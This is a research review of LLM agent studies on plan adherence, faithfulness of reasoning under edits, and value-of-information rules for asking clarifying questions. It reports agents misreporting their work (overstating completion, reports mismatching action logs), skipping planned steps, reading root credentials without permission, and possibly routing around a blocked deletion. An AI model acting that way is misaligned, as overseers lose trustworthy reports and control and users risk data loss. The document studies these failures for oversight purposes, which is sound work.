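In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time, with the plan available to them. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). A program counted a run as following the plan if it could match every checkable step to an action in the declared order, even if there were extra actions in between.

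| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 68% | 42% | 61% |

On ALFWorld, agents followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the program's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). An agent may also have a good reason to depart from its plan, for instance if the first cupboard it opens already contains what it needs.

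Results improved when the harness ran the plan instead of just showing it to the model. DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% when the harness tried several plans and kept the most promising result. Some of that gain came from the extra attempts, but a harness that divided the task into subgoals and delegated each one still reached 84%. Another model's ratings of plan quality on ALFWorld had almost no correlation with success.

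In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied plans that the agent receives instead of writing. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs, with four models and eight variations of the instructions. The standard plan is to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They scored each run on three measures:

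- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out.
- Order compliance is the share of the planned phases that first appeared in the right order.
- Phase fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds other kinds of work.

The overall score is the cube root of their product:

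plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

Devstral-small followed the plan's phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often left phases out or reordered them. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, the phase that tests whether the agent is right about where the bug is. Compliance was higher in runs that fixed the bug, though easy bugs may make both compliance and a fix more likely. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, compliance was 13% lower on average. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and led to more successful fixes.

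An average like this can be fairly high even when the agent skips the one step that matters. Suppose the plan for the server is to check the backup log, delete archive and report the space freed. If the agent skips the log and destroys the only copy of the user's files, phase compliance and order compliance are both 2/3 and phase fidelity is 1, so the overall score is still about 0.76.

The strongest models of late 2026 may follow plans more closely than the models in these two studies. But an overseer should not rely on an agent's own account of whether it followed its plan. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites other recent work in which agents agreed to instructions about how to work and then broke them, overstated what they had finished, or wrote reports that did not match their action logs.

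### Changing one assumption to see whether the plan changes

The most direct way to find out whether a plan depends on an assumption is to change the assumption and have the agent plan again. For the server, a tester would keep the request and the folder listing the same but replace "archive has a backup" with "archive has no backup". The agent should now compress the folder, copy it first or ask the user. Since a model can produce different plans from identical input, the tester also needs to rerun the unedited version a few times. Changing something irrelevant, such as the folder's creation date, gives another useful comparison.

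Not all the other assumptions can stay fixed. If the agent also wrote "a mistaken deletion would be easy to reverse", that followed from there being a backup, so keeping it would give the agent contradictory premises. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a version of the test for agents that replaces one step of the reasoning with one that contradicts it, then reruns the agent from there so that later steps can change too.

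Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 open models in *Breaking the Chain*. They chose tasks in which an exact rule turns the model's intermediate notes into its decision, so each edit to the notes has one correct consequence. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model marks six to eight statements as true or false and adds up their weights. If the experimenters flip one mark, the score should change by a known amount. The other tasks were checking claims through yes-or-no questions, checking statements against tables, and tracing the steps of short programs.

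Before any edit, the models' verdicts on claims agreed with their own notes 72% of the time on average. They agreed both before and after an edit only 49% of the time. The average drop was between 18 and 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks, and smaller on the tables, where the models often contradicted their notes even before an edit. Agreement between a model's notes and its decision therefore doesn't show that the decision depends on the notes.

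The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop, from 74% to 16% when tracing programs, probably because it could work out the answer from the program without the edited trace. The strongest models dropped by only 6 to 13 points on tasks such as grading, where the notes were hard to do without. An agent might likewise ignore an edit about the backup if the folder's name and contents seemed to settle the matter.

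Ignoring a false edit to a program trace is arguably good judgement. An overseer's edits are supposed to be corrections, so it is more worrying that the models generally followed corrections to their notes less often than edits that introduced an error. Part of the difference may arise because the experimenters could only correct notes that the model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder. Somov and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so newer agents that reason at length could behave differently.

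Stronger instructions to follow the notes helped only a little. Training the models to follow edited notes helped much more, and having an external tool calculate the decision from the notes removed most of the problem.

#### What a pass or a fail shows

If the plan changes as it should, the overseer learns that correcting this assumption would probably work in this situation. The result does not prove that the agent relied on the assumption when it first made the plan. "Archive has no backup" may have been new information to the agent, which might have responded the same way even if it had made up the assumption it originally stated. The overseer also learns nothing about assumptions missing from the list.

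The new plan also has to make sense. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of test, counts reasoning as faithful only if the edit has some effect and the reasoning and the answer remain consistent with each other. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded measure instead, which is how much the edit lowers the log-probability of the original answer:

faithfulness = log p(original answer | original reasoning) − log p(original answer | edited reasoning)

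If removing the backup lowers the probability of the deletion plan from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is about 2.2 using natural logarithms. The score can detect an influence too weak to change the final choice. But it measures only how much less likely the old plan becomes, and the new plan could be to delete a different folder that also has no backup.

A fail is harder to interpret. The agent may have invented the assumption. It may have another sufficient reason for the plan, such as a belief that the files are worthless, in which case the plan did not depend on the backup. It may have rejected the edit, or accepted it and failed to draw the conclusion, as Haiku did at the poker table. Asking the agent afterwards whether a backup exists helps distinguish the last two. If it answers "no" and still plans to delete the folder, the overseer has to restrict the action itself, because another correction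 to the belief is unlikely to help.

### When an unfaithful statement is still useful

Whether the archive folder has a backup does not depend on why the agent mentioned one. If the agent picked the folder for its size and mentioned the backup only as an afterthought, the user can still check the log, find no backup and stop the deletion.

The harness can also enforce what the agent states. Once the agent has written that it will confirm the backup first, the harness can refuse any command to delete archive until the log shows a successful backup. Whether the agent would have followed through on its own then matters much less. The external tool that Somov and colleagues used is similar in that it removes the last step from the model's control.

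This is a good reason to ask for assumptions even from a model whose reasoning is only partly faithful, but it holds only if the right assumption is on the list, because reviewers can't check one that was left out. A list of true but irrelevant assumptions could make matters worse, since reviewers tend to trust reasoning that sounds plausible. An agent with a reason to conceal something could supply such a list.

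For consequential steps, it therefore seems better to ask the agent what must be true for the step to be safe than why it chose the step. The agent's explanation of why it chose the archive folder is useful only if it is faithful, and the truthful answer may just be "it was the largest folder". People and other models can check its answer to "What must be true before anyone deletes this?" for errors and omissions without knowing what went on inside the agent.

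Faithfulness still matters for whatever the harness does not enforce. If the user reports that the backup is missing and the harness blocks the deletion, an agent that never relied on the backup may look for another way to remove the folder, such as overwriting it with something smaller. Strict enforcement can also do harm when the plan is bad. Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan reduced the agents' success more than having no plan, so a harness that holds an agent to its plan should still let it stop and revise the plan when a premise turns out to be false.

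## Choosing which assumptions to raise

Even a plan to delete one folder relies on many assumptions. A user who had to confirm them all would save little time by using the agent, so the agent or its harness has to pick the few assumptions worth raising.

Having an agent mark its doubtful assumptions is not enough. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested a language-model agent that turns engineering briefs into specifications for design software. In one setting, the agent noted an assumption for five of its six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of its 41 right ones. Following up every such note would have uncovered an error about one time in five. Even when allowed to ask about items it had marked as assumed, the agent did not ask.

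### What a question is worth

The value of information provides a rule for choosing. Suppose the agent can delete archive now, copy it somewhere first, or ask whether a backup exists. The costs below are in minutes of delay or extra work, and all of them are illustrative. Deleting the only copy costs 1,000 minutes, copying first costs 30 and asking costs 5. Deleting a folder that does have a backup costs nothing. If p is the chance that there is no backup, and the user always knows the answer, the expected costs are:

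- **Delete now:** 1,000p
- **Copy first:** 30
- **Ask:** 5 + 30p, because the agent copies the folder if the answer is no and deletes it if the answer is yes

At a 5% chance that there is no backup, deleting costs 50 minutes on average, copying 30 and asking 6.5. The value of the information is the cost of the best plan without the answer, minus the average cost of the best plans with it:

value of information = min(1,000p, 30) − 30p

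At 5%, this is 28.5 minutes, much more than the 5 minutes the question takes. Asking is better than deleting when p is above about 0.5%, and better than copying when p is below about 83%. Below that range, the belief is safe enough to act on. Above it, the agent should copy the folder without asking, because the answer will almost certainly be no.

The answer saves the most time, 29 minutes on average, when p is 3%, where deleting and copying lose the same amount of time on average. At 50% the agent is most unsure about the backup, but copying is already clearly better than deleting, so the answer saves only 15 minutes on average. A method that picks whichever question removes the most uncertainty can therefore pick the wrong one. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses a method of this kind to create training data. Several models answer the same request, a program groups their answers by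 meaning, and the method picks the question whose answer leaves the least disagreement among them. That may work well for a request like "recommend some coffee shops", but the calculation ignores how much harm a wrong assumption would do.

People also give unhelpful or wrong answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes the same comparison for a robot that has to diagnose its own failure. The robot incurs a penalty of 1 for any repair, another 10 if the repair is wrong, and 3 for asking a question. The published formula and figures correspond to a person who answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. A robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for a question is 10, the robot should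 never ask.

### Stating the assumption and proceeding

The agent could instead show the user its plan and premises and rely on the user to notice a false one. If the review takes five minutes and the user's catch rate is r, the expected cost is:

review = 5 + p × [30r + 1,000(1 − r)]

At a 5% chance of no backup, this comes to 55 − 48.5r. If the user raises no false alarms, review has a lower expected loss than copying only when the user would catch the false premise more than about 52% of the time. If the user also wrongly objected to a fifth of true premises, each time causing a needless copy, the catch rate would have to exceed 63%.

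The same formula covers a notice that states the assumption and gives the user a few minutes to object. A notice takes less of the user's time than a question. The table's figures for notices are based on a one-minute reading time and an 80% chance that the user catches a false assumption in time. The figures for asking are still based on a user who always knows the answer.

| Chance of no backup | Delete now | State and proceed | Ask | Copy first |
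|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **1.0** | 1.2 | 5.0 | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | **3.2** | 5.3 | 30 |
| 5% | 50 | 12.2 | **6.5** | 30 |
| 90% | 900 | 202.6 | 32 | **30** |

With these figures, the notice is best when p is between about 0.13% and 2.1%. It suits assumptions that are probably true but not safe enough to leave unmentioned. When p is 5%, the user would have to catch about 92% of false premises for the notice to do as well as the question.

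The choice also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. Suppose an agent moving an archive to another disk has a 5% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess takes ten minutes to reverse. Acting without asking loses half a minute on average, so a question that takes five minutes isn't worthwhile. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), on agents that respond to speech, gives a similar calculation. When a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act without asking if it is at least 85% sure. When a mistake is irreversible and does ten times as much harm, the agent should be at least 97% sure.

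### Estimating the value with a language model

A real agent doesn't know p or the costs. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what the user might want and estimates the probability of each possibility. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers, revises its probabilities as if it had received each one, and works out how good its best action would then be. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

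The researchers tested this method on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease from a patient's messages, worth 10. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using this method. The best alternative scored 3.65, after the researchers had tuned its settings for that penalty. The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions in the main comparisons.

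The value-of-information agent did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate estimates, it should do at least as well on average as an agent that never asks, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The candidate questions also came from a prepared set, which an agent on a server wouldn't have.

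### Separating doubts about the request from doubts about the action

An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and only an unclear request is a good reason to question the user. A single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report them separately at every step:

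1. The agent reasons about the situation.
2. It rates its uncertainty about the request, where 0 means fully specified, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing.
3. It explains that rating, then proposes an action and says how confident it is that the action will help.
4. If the uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or more, it asks for clarification instead of acting.

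Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping simulation (WebShop) and a household simulation (ALFWorld), then tested five models. On the household tasks, agents using the new method averaged an F1 of 0.68 for asking when details were missing. Agents that reported a single confidence score averaged 0.39, or 0.50 if they could also see their earlier scores. On the shopping tasks, the new method averaged 0.46 and the other two averaged 0.18 and 0.21.

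These gains are less impressive than they look. Since half the tasks lacked details, an agent that asked every time would have an F1 of about 0.67. The extra instructions also seemed to distract the agents from the task. Average success across all the benchmarks fell only slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's success on the modified household tasks fell from 54% to 23%. Training may work better than instructions. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates what the user wants from what the model predicts for each setting a tool needs. According to Matsnev, the paper's training method raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

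Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, use a separate agent to spot missing information, so that the agent writing the code doesn't have to. They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real software bug reports from which they had removed information. The pair of agents solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the study, reports 54.8% with no questions and 70.4% with the full reports. The pair asked nothing on just under a third of tasks and solved 76.9% of those, about the same as the 77.6% for an agent that couldn't ask, so it seems to have chosen well when not to ask.

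The backup doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a user can clearly ask for archive to be deleted and still be wrong about the backup. The missing information is about the server, and the log may be a better source than the user. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) gives an agent in a text simulation the option to inspect things for itself. If inspecting would settle the matter, the agent should do it whenever the loss from inspecting is smaller than the expected loss from its best alternative. Reading the server log takes seconds, so the agent should do that before it considers a five-minute question.

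### Testing whether the answer would change anything

A question is only useful if different answers would lead to different actions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, test this directly for code, in four stages:

1. A model proposes many questions about the request, with two plausible answers to each. It repeats this until two rounds in a row produce nothing new or it reaches a limit.
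2. It discards questions that don't concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To discard a question as already answered, it must cite the text that settles it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs in each group agree on a result and the two groups' results differ.
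4. It asks up to five of the surviving questions, one at a time, skipping any that earlier answers have made unnecessary.

Requiring agreement within each group stops a bug in one program from looking like a real difference between the answers. This test is much like changing one assumption and having an agent plan again, but it happens before anyone has asked the question.

Fang and colleagues tested four models on ClarifyCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with reference lists of the important questions. They used 419 underspecified tasks and 80 fully specified ones. Precision and recall here measure how well the agent's questions match those lists.

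| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |
| Ask or Assume? | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Simple prompt to ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |

ClarifyGPT also compares how programs behave, but it generates them from the original request instead of from different answers to a particular question, so disagreement may only mean that one program has a bug. Removing the program comparison from CONTRA, with GPT-5-mini as the model, lowered precision from 36% to 28% and raised recall from 35% to 39%. The comparison therefore filters out many useless questions, along with a few good ones.

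Better questions led to only slightly better programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed their tests, compared with 62.5% for the simple prompt. The agent still missed most of the listed questions, and it may sometimes have guessed the right answer without asking.

The test can also miss differences that don't appear in a program's output. If a login function returns only "true" or "false", versions that use MD5 and bcrypt would give the same results for every password, so CONTRA would discard the question even though the choice matters for security. But a trivial difference in formatting would pass the test. For the server, a similar test would show that the answer about the backup changes the plan, but not that getting it wrong would mean losing 1,000 minutes.

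Fang and colleagues also built a version for Claude Code that reviews decisions after the agent has written the code. In a trial on 40 tasks, it reported 262 decisions. Of these, 116 were found only by an independent review, so even a good selection from the agent's own list would not have shown them to the developer.

### Rewarding questions that people can answer

Even an important question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually send the error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of the program's cache. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to take into account whether the user is likely to know the answer.

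Researchers removed different kinds of information from software bug reports and measured how often an agent still fixed the bug. The overall success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then used Shapley values, which divide credit among several factors, to estimate how strongly each kind of information was associated with success. Error messages ranked highest, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

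They then trained the model with a reward that is the average of four scores:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity:** the share that aren't generic or near-duplicates of other questions.
- **Answerability:** the share whose answers appear in the original, complete report.
- **Relevance:** how strongly the kind of information requested is associated with success.

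A set of questions that falls below the required score at one stage gets no points for that stage or any later one. The order matters because a question that the report already answers would otherwise easily get a point for answerability.

On 250 underspecified reports, the agent solved 36.8% after CLARITI's questions and 35.6% after GPT-5's, a difference of three tasks. But CLARITI asked fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the complete reports.

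Training without the answerability stage reduced success to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by filling the agent's context with useless text. This may not fully explain the drop, because the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34%, yet the agent solved 29.6% of tasks when GPT-5 nano asked the questions. A simulated user answered from the complete report, so the results don't show what real people would know. But the low shares suggest that even the better models mostly asked for things the report's author hadn't supplied.

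### Learning what an answer is worth to a particular agent

The usual value-of-information calculation assumes that the agent will make the best use of the answer. The poker experiments showed that agents often don't. A question is worthless if the agent will delete the folder whatever the user says. It also adds nothing if the agent was about to read the backup log anyway.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the value for the agent as it actually behaves. They pause a simulated conversation and run it forward several times in two ways. In some runs the agent first asks a chosen question, and in the others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own. The user's hidden goal stays the same in both. The result is what they call the residual query value:

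residual query value = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

A small controller learns to predict this value from the conversation so far, and the agent learns from the same runs. The process repeats because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. The agent may get better at using answers, which makes asking more valuable, or better at working without them. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

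With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks. It succeeded on 63.7% of travel-planning tasks, against 50.5% for the best alternative. On IN3, which tests whether an agent recognises underspecified requests, it scored 84.0% against 77.5%. Some gains were much smaller, such as 29.8% against 29.0% on a puzzle game. Freezing the controller after its initial training lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings tested.

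The paper also compared this with choosing questions by how much the answers would reveal. If an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that land at different times, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle the choice. Guiding training by how much the answers would reveal gave worse results than no guidance in two of the six settings.

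The method needs a simulator that can replay the same conversation with the same user goal, which is hard to do with real people. Training also can't involve deleting real archives to teach an agent the value of asking about a backup.

### Where the rule breaks down

#### Badly calibrated probabilities

Asking is best across a wide range of probabilities, so the agent can often make the right choice even when its estimate is inaccurate. Mistaking a 5% chance of no backup for a 20% chance makes little difference. But if the true chance is 5% and the agent estimates 0.1%, it will delete the folder without asking, which loses an average of 50 minutes instead of 6.5.

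Models are often overconfident. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate with every method and on every benchmark, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. Those scores were for whole tasks, so they don't directly show how well a model judges a single assumption. They were still useful for ranking, since runs with lower confidence tended to fail more often. It therefore seems safer to use such scores to decide which assumption to raise first, and to base the cut-off for raising one on how often similar assumptions have turned out false.

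The agent also has to take into account how much damage an action could do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents unclear instructions for maintaining software systems and varied the hints about potential damage. The hints only weakly affected what the agents did. A harness could rate the potential damage itself, for example by treating every permanent deletion as high-risk.

#### Possibilities the agent has not considered

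The calculation covers only possibilities that someone has listed. If the PocketOS agent never considered that the storage volume might also hold live data, it could not have put a sensible value on asking about it.

A safer plan can protect against problems that nobody has thought of. Suppose that even if the backup exists, there is a 3% chance that deleting the archive would destroy something important for an unlisted reason, and that a copy would prevent the loss. The average time lost by asking about the backup and then deleting rises from 6.5 minutes to 35, so copying, at 30 minutes, becomes the better plan. This is a reason to prefer reversible steps on unfamiliar systems, even when asking a question looks quicker.

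#### Assumptions that matter only together

Suppose deletion is safe only if a backup exists and someone still has the password to open it. Each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being false. If the agent asks only about the backup and the answer is yes, there is still a 20% chance that no one has the password and the files would be lost, so the agent should copy the folder anyway. Neither question can change the plan by itself, so each has a net value of −5 minutes. Asking about one, then about the other if the first answer is yes, takes 19.8 minutes on average, including the time to copy the folder if either answer is no. Copying without asking takes 30 minutes. An agent that looks only one question ahead, as in Dong and colleagues' method, would ask neither.

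Checking every combination of assumptions quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. The agent can instead group the assumptions that a single irreversible step depends on and raise them in one message. It should not treat the group as if it were as safe as its least likely assumption. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* uses the fact that the chance of several things all being true can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, but this is only an upper limit. If ten assumptions are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are could be as low as 90%.

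#### Attention worn down by repeated requests

Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The user may find the tenth request of the day more annoying than the first and read it less carefully. In the review example, if earlier requests reduce the user's catch rate from 90% to 50%, the expected loss from reviewing the deletion rises from about 11 minutes to 31. Each earlier request could have seemed worth five minutes because the calculation left out its effect on this review.

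One remedy is to limit the number of interruptions, so that the agent has to choose which questions to ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets such a limit on optional questions from customer-service agents. To judge a question, a model lists the possible answers that would lead the agent to act differently and estimates how likely each one is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts interruptions, questions and loss of privacy separately, and each can have its own limit. It also requires permission for external actions, however good the expected result. An agent that doesn't know whether it has authorisation may ask for it, but may not take the action without it. If the agent has reached its limit when it has to archive the folder, it can copy the folder first and delete nothing that it can't restore.

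## When agents ask clarifying questions and what the answers are worth

A rule for choosing questions only helps if the agent stops to ask. Researchers test whether agents do by taking tasks they can usually complete and removing something from the request. The results depend heavily on what is missing. Agents sometimes ask when they can't tell what they are supposed to produce, but they rarely ask when they could finish the job by assuming they have permission.

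### Missing goals, context and constraints

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of gap in a request, using the same 48 tasks for each. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. A request can lack a goal (what the result should be), context (which files, people or sources to use) or constraints (what the agent may open or change). For each kind, the researchers wrote one version of the request that left the information ambiguous and another that left it out. They ran these six versions and the full request three times with five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

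A run counted as successful if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. It was compliant if the agent kept to the constraints in the full request, including any missing from the agent's version of the request.

| Request | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked | Estimated gain in success if answered |
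|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

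Without a clear goal, agents usually failed to finish but seldom broke a constraint. When context was missing, they also left most tasks unfinished, and they used the most tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). They processed about 174,000 per run, compared with 107,000 for the full request, probably because they spent time finding and comparing possible sources.

When requests left out constraints, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with the full request, but only 4.7% of runs were compliant and none succeeded. A missing goal eventually hinders the work, but an agent can violate an unstated prohibition without noticing. An agent that opens a file assumes it is allowed to, and if the file opens, nothing in the work contradicts that assumption.

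The zero overstates the agents' carelessness, because some requests encouraged violations. One task is to find three times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles, and the tool that opens them carries a warning that the contents are private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warning, and tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens a protected profile is following its instructions as written.

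When the model GLM-5.3, running in the Codex harness, had to create a storage bucket without being told the constraints, it read an account profile and a packet of root credentials in all three attempts. It read neither when the request prohibited it. Root credentials are plainly sensitive, so a cautious agent might have asked before opening them, even without a rule against it.

### How much asking depends on the harness

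Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked for information or permission in an average of 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. The averages for the five models ranged from 6.8% to 18.2%.

Some models ask questions more often in NullClaw than in OpenClaw, while others ask less often. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. A model that asks sensible questions in one product therefore may not do so in another. The settings may also have discouraged questions. Codex, for example, ran in a non-interactive mode with its approval prompts switched off.

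An agent may not ask for information even when it is clearly stuck. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex left the task unfinished without breaking a constraint in 112 of 141 runs. It asked for information in 55 of those 112.

### Why the gains are estimates

Nobody answered these questions. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the request was complete. Runs without a question kept their original results. The estimated gain is therefore:

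gain = share of runs with a question × average improvement in those runs

When the goal was missing, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs. Answers would have improved those runs by about 76 points on average, or 24.1 points averaged over all runs. When constraints were missing, answers would have improved the runs with questions by nearly as much, 64.8 points, but agents asked in only 4.9% of runs, so the average gain over all runs is 3.2 points.

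The method probably overestimates what those questions would have achieved. It assumes that one question recovers all the information missing from the request, and that the agent then works as if it had known this from the start. It also doesn't count violations committed before the question, so an agent that read the root credentials and then asked whether it was allowed to would get the same compliance score as one that had known the rules.

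Agents often don't ask about everything they need to know in one message. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed technical requirements from short programming problems and had agents question a scripted user. The best agent, GPT-5-Coder, identified 66% of the missing requirements in its first message and had recovered 95% by the end of the conversation, which requires a user who is willing to keep answering.

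The estimates suggest what users should write first. Huang and colleagues recommend stating the constraints, then the required result, then the files and sources to use. In the server example, a user with time for only one extra sentence should write "don't delete anything that isn't backed up" rather than how much space they need. The agent might ask how much space to free, but if it doesn't know about the restriction, it will probably start deleting without asking.

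### Asking too much and too little

Other experiments let agents get answers to their questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from 285 versions of longer tasks and gave agents a tool to question a simulated user, a language model that had the missing text. They reported success as pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds.

On MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that use real online services and other tools, five models solved 39% to 47% of the incomplete tasks without the question tool and 65% to 78% with it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. A model that graded the conversations flagged needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions.

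Frequent questions were worthwhile on the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had a 73% success rate without the tool for asking questions, never used it.

What an agent was told about the user changed how often it asked questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. Over 300 runs, the agent asked 124 questions for the busy user, 186 with no description of the user, and 266 for the waiting user. The answers raised its score for partial progress by 16.7, 23.3 and 25.6 points, respectively. Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, while going from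 186 to 266 added only 2.3.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied questions that agents should have asked but didn't. They modified 300 software and database tasks so that each had three to five "blockers", or pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races without saying how quick a stop has to be. Agents couldn't find the answers by searching and were very unlikely to guess them, so they could pass only by asking about every blocker.

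| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Blockers the agent asked about | Questions that addressed a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |

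Success is much lower than the share of blockers found because missing one blocker is enough to fail. If an agent had an independent 61.2% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 39.3% success rate. A plan that rests on four false assumptions also fails if the agent corrects only three of them.

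Agents didn't always ask a question when they noticed a gap. In 45% of the Claude runs that failed by not doing what the user wanted, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without recognising that anything was missing.

Models have improved since then. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask about blockers, and training it on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. Scale Labs later ranked models on the same benchmark. Muse Wonder 1.0 scored highest, at 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. Both scores are higher than any April result for agents that had to ask, whether that result measured tasks solved, blockers found or relevant questions.

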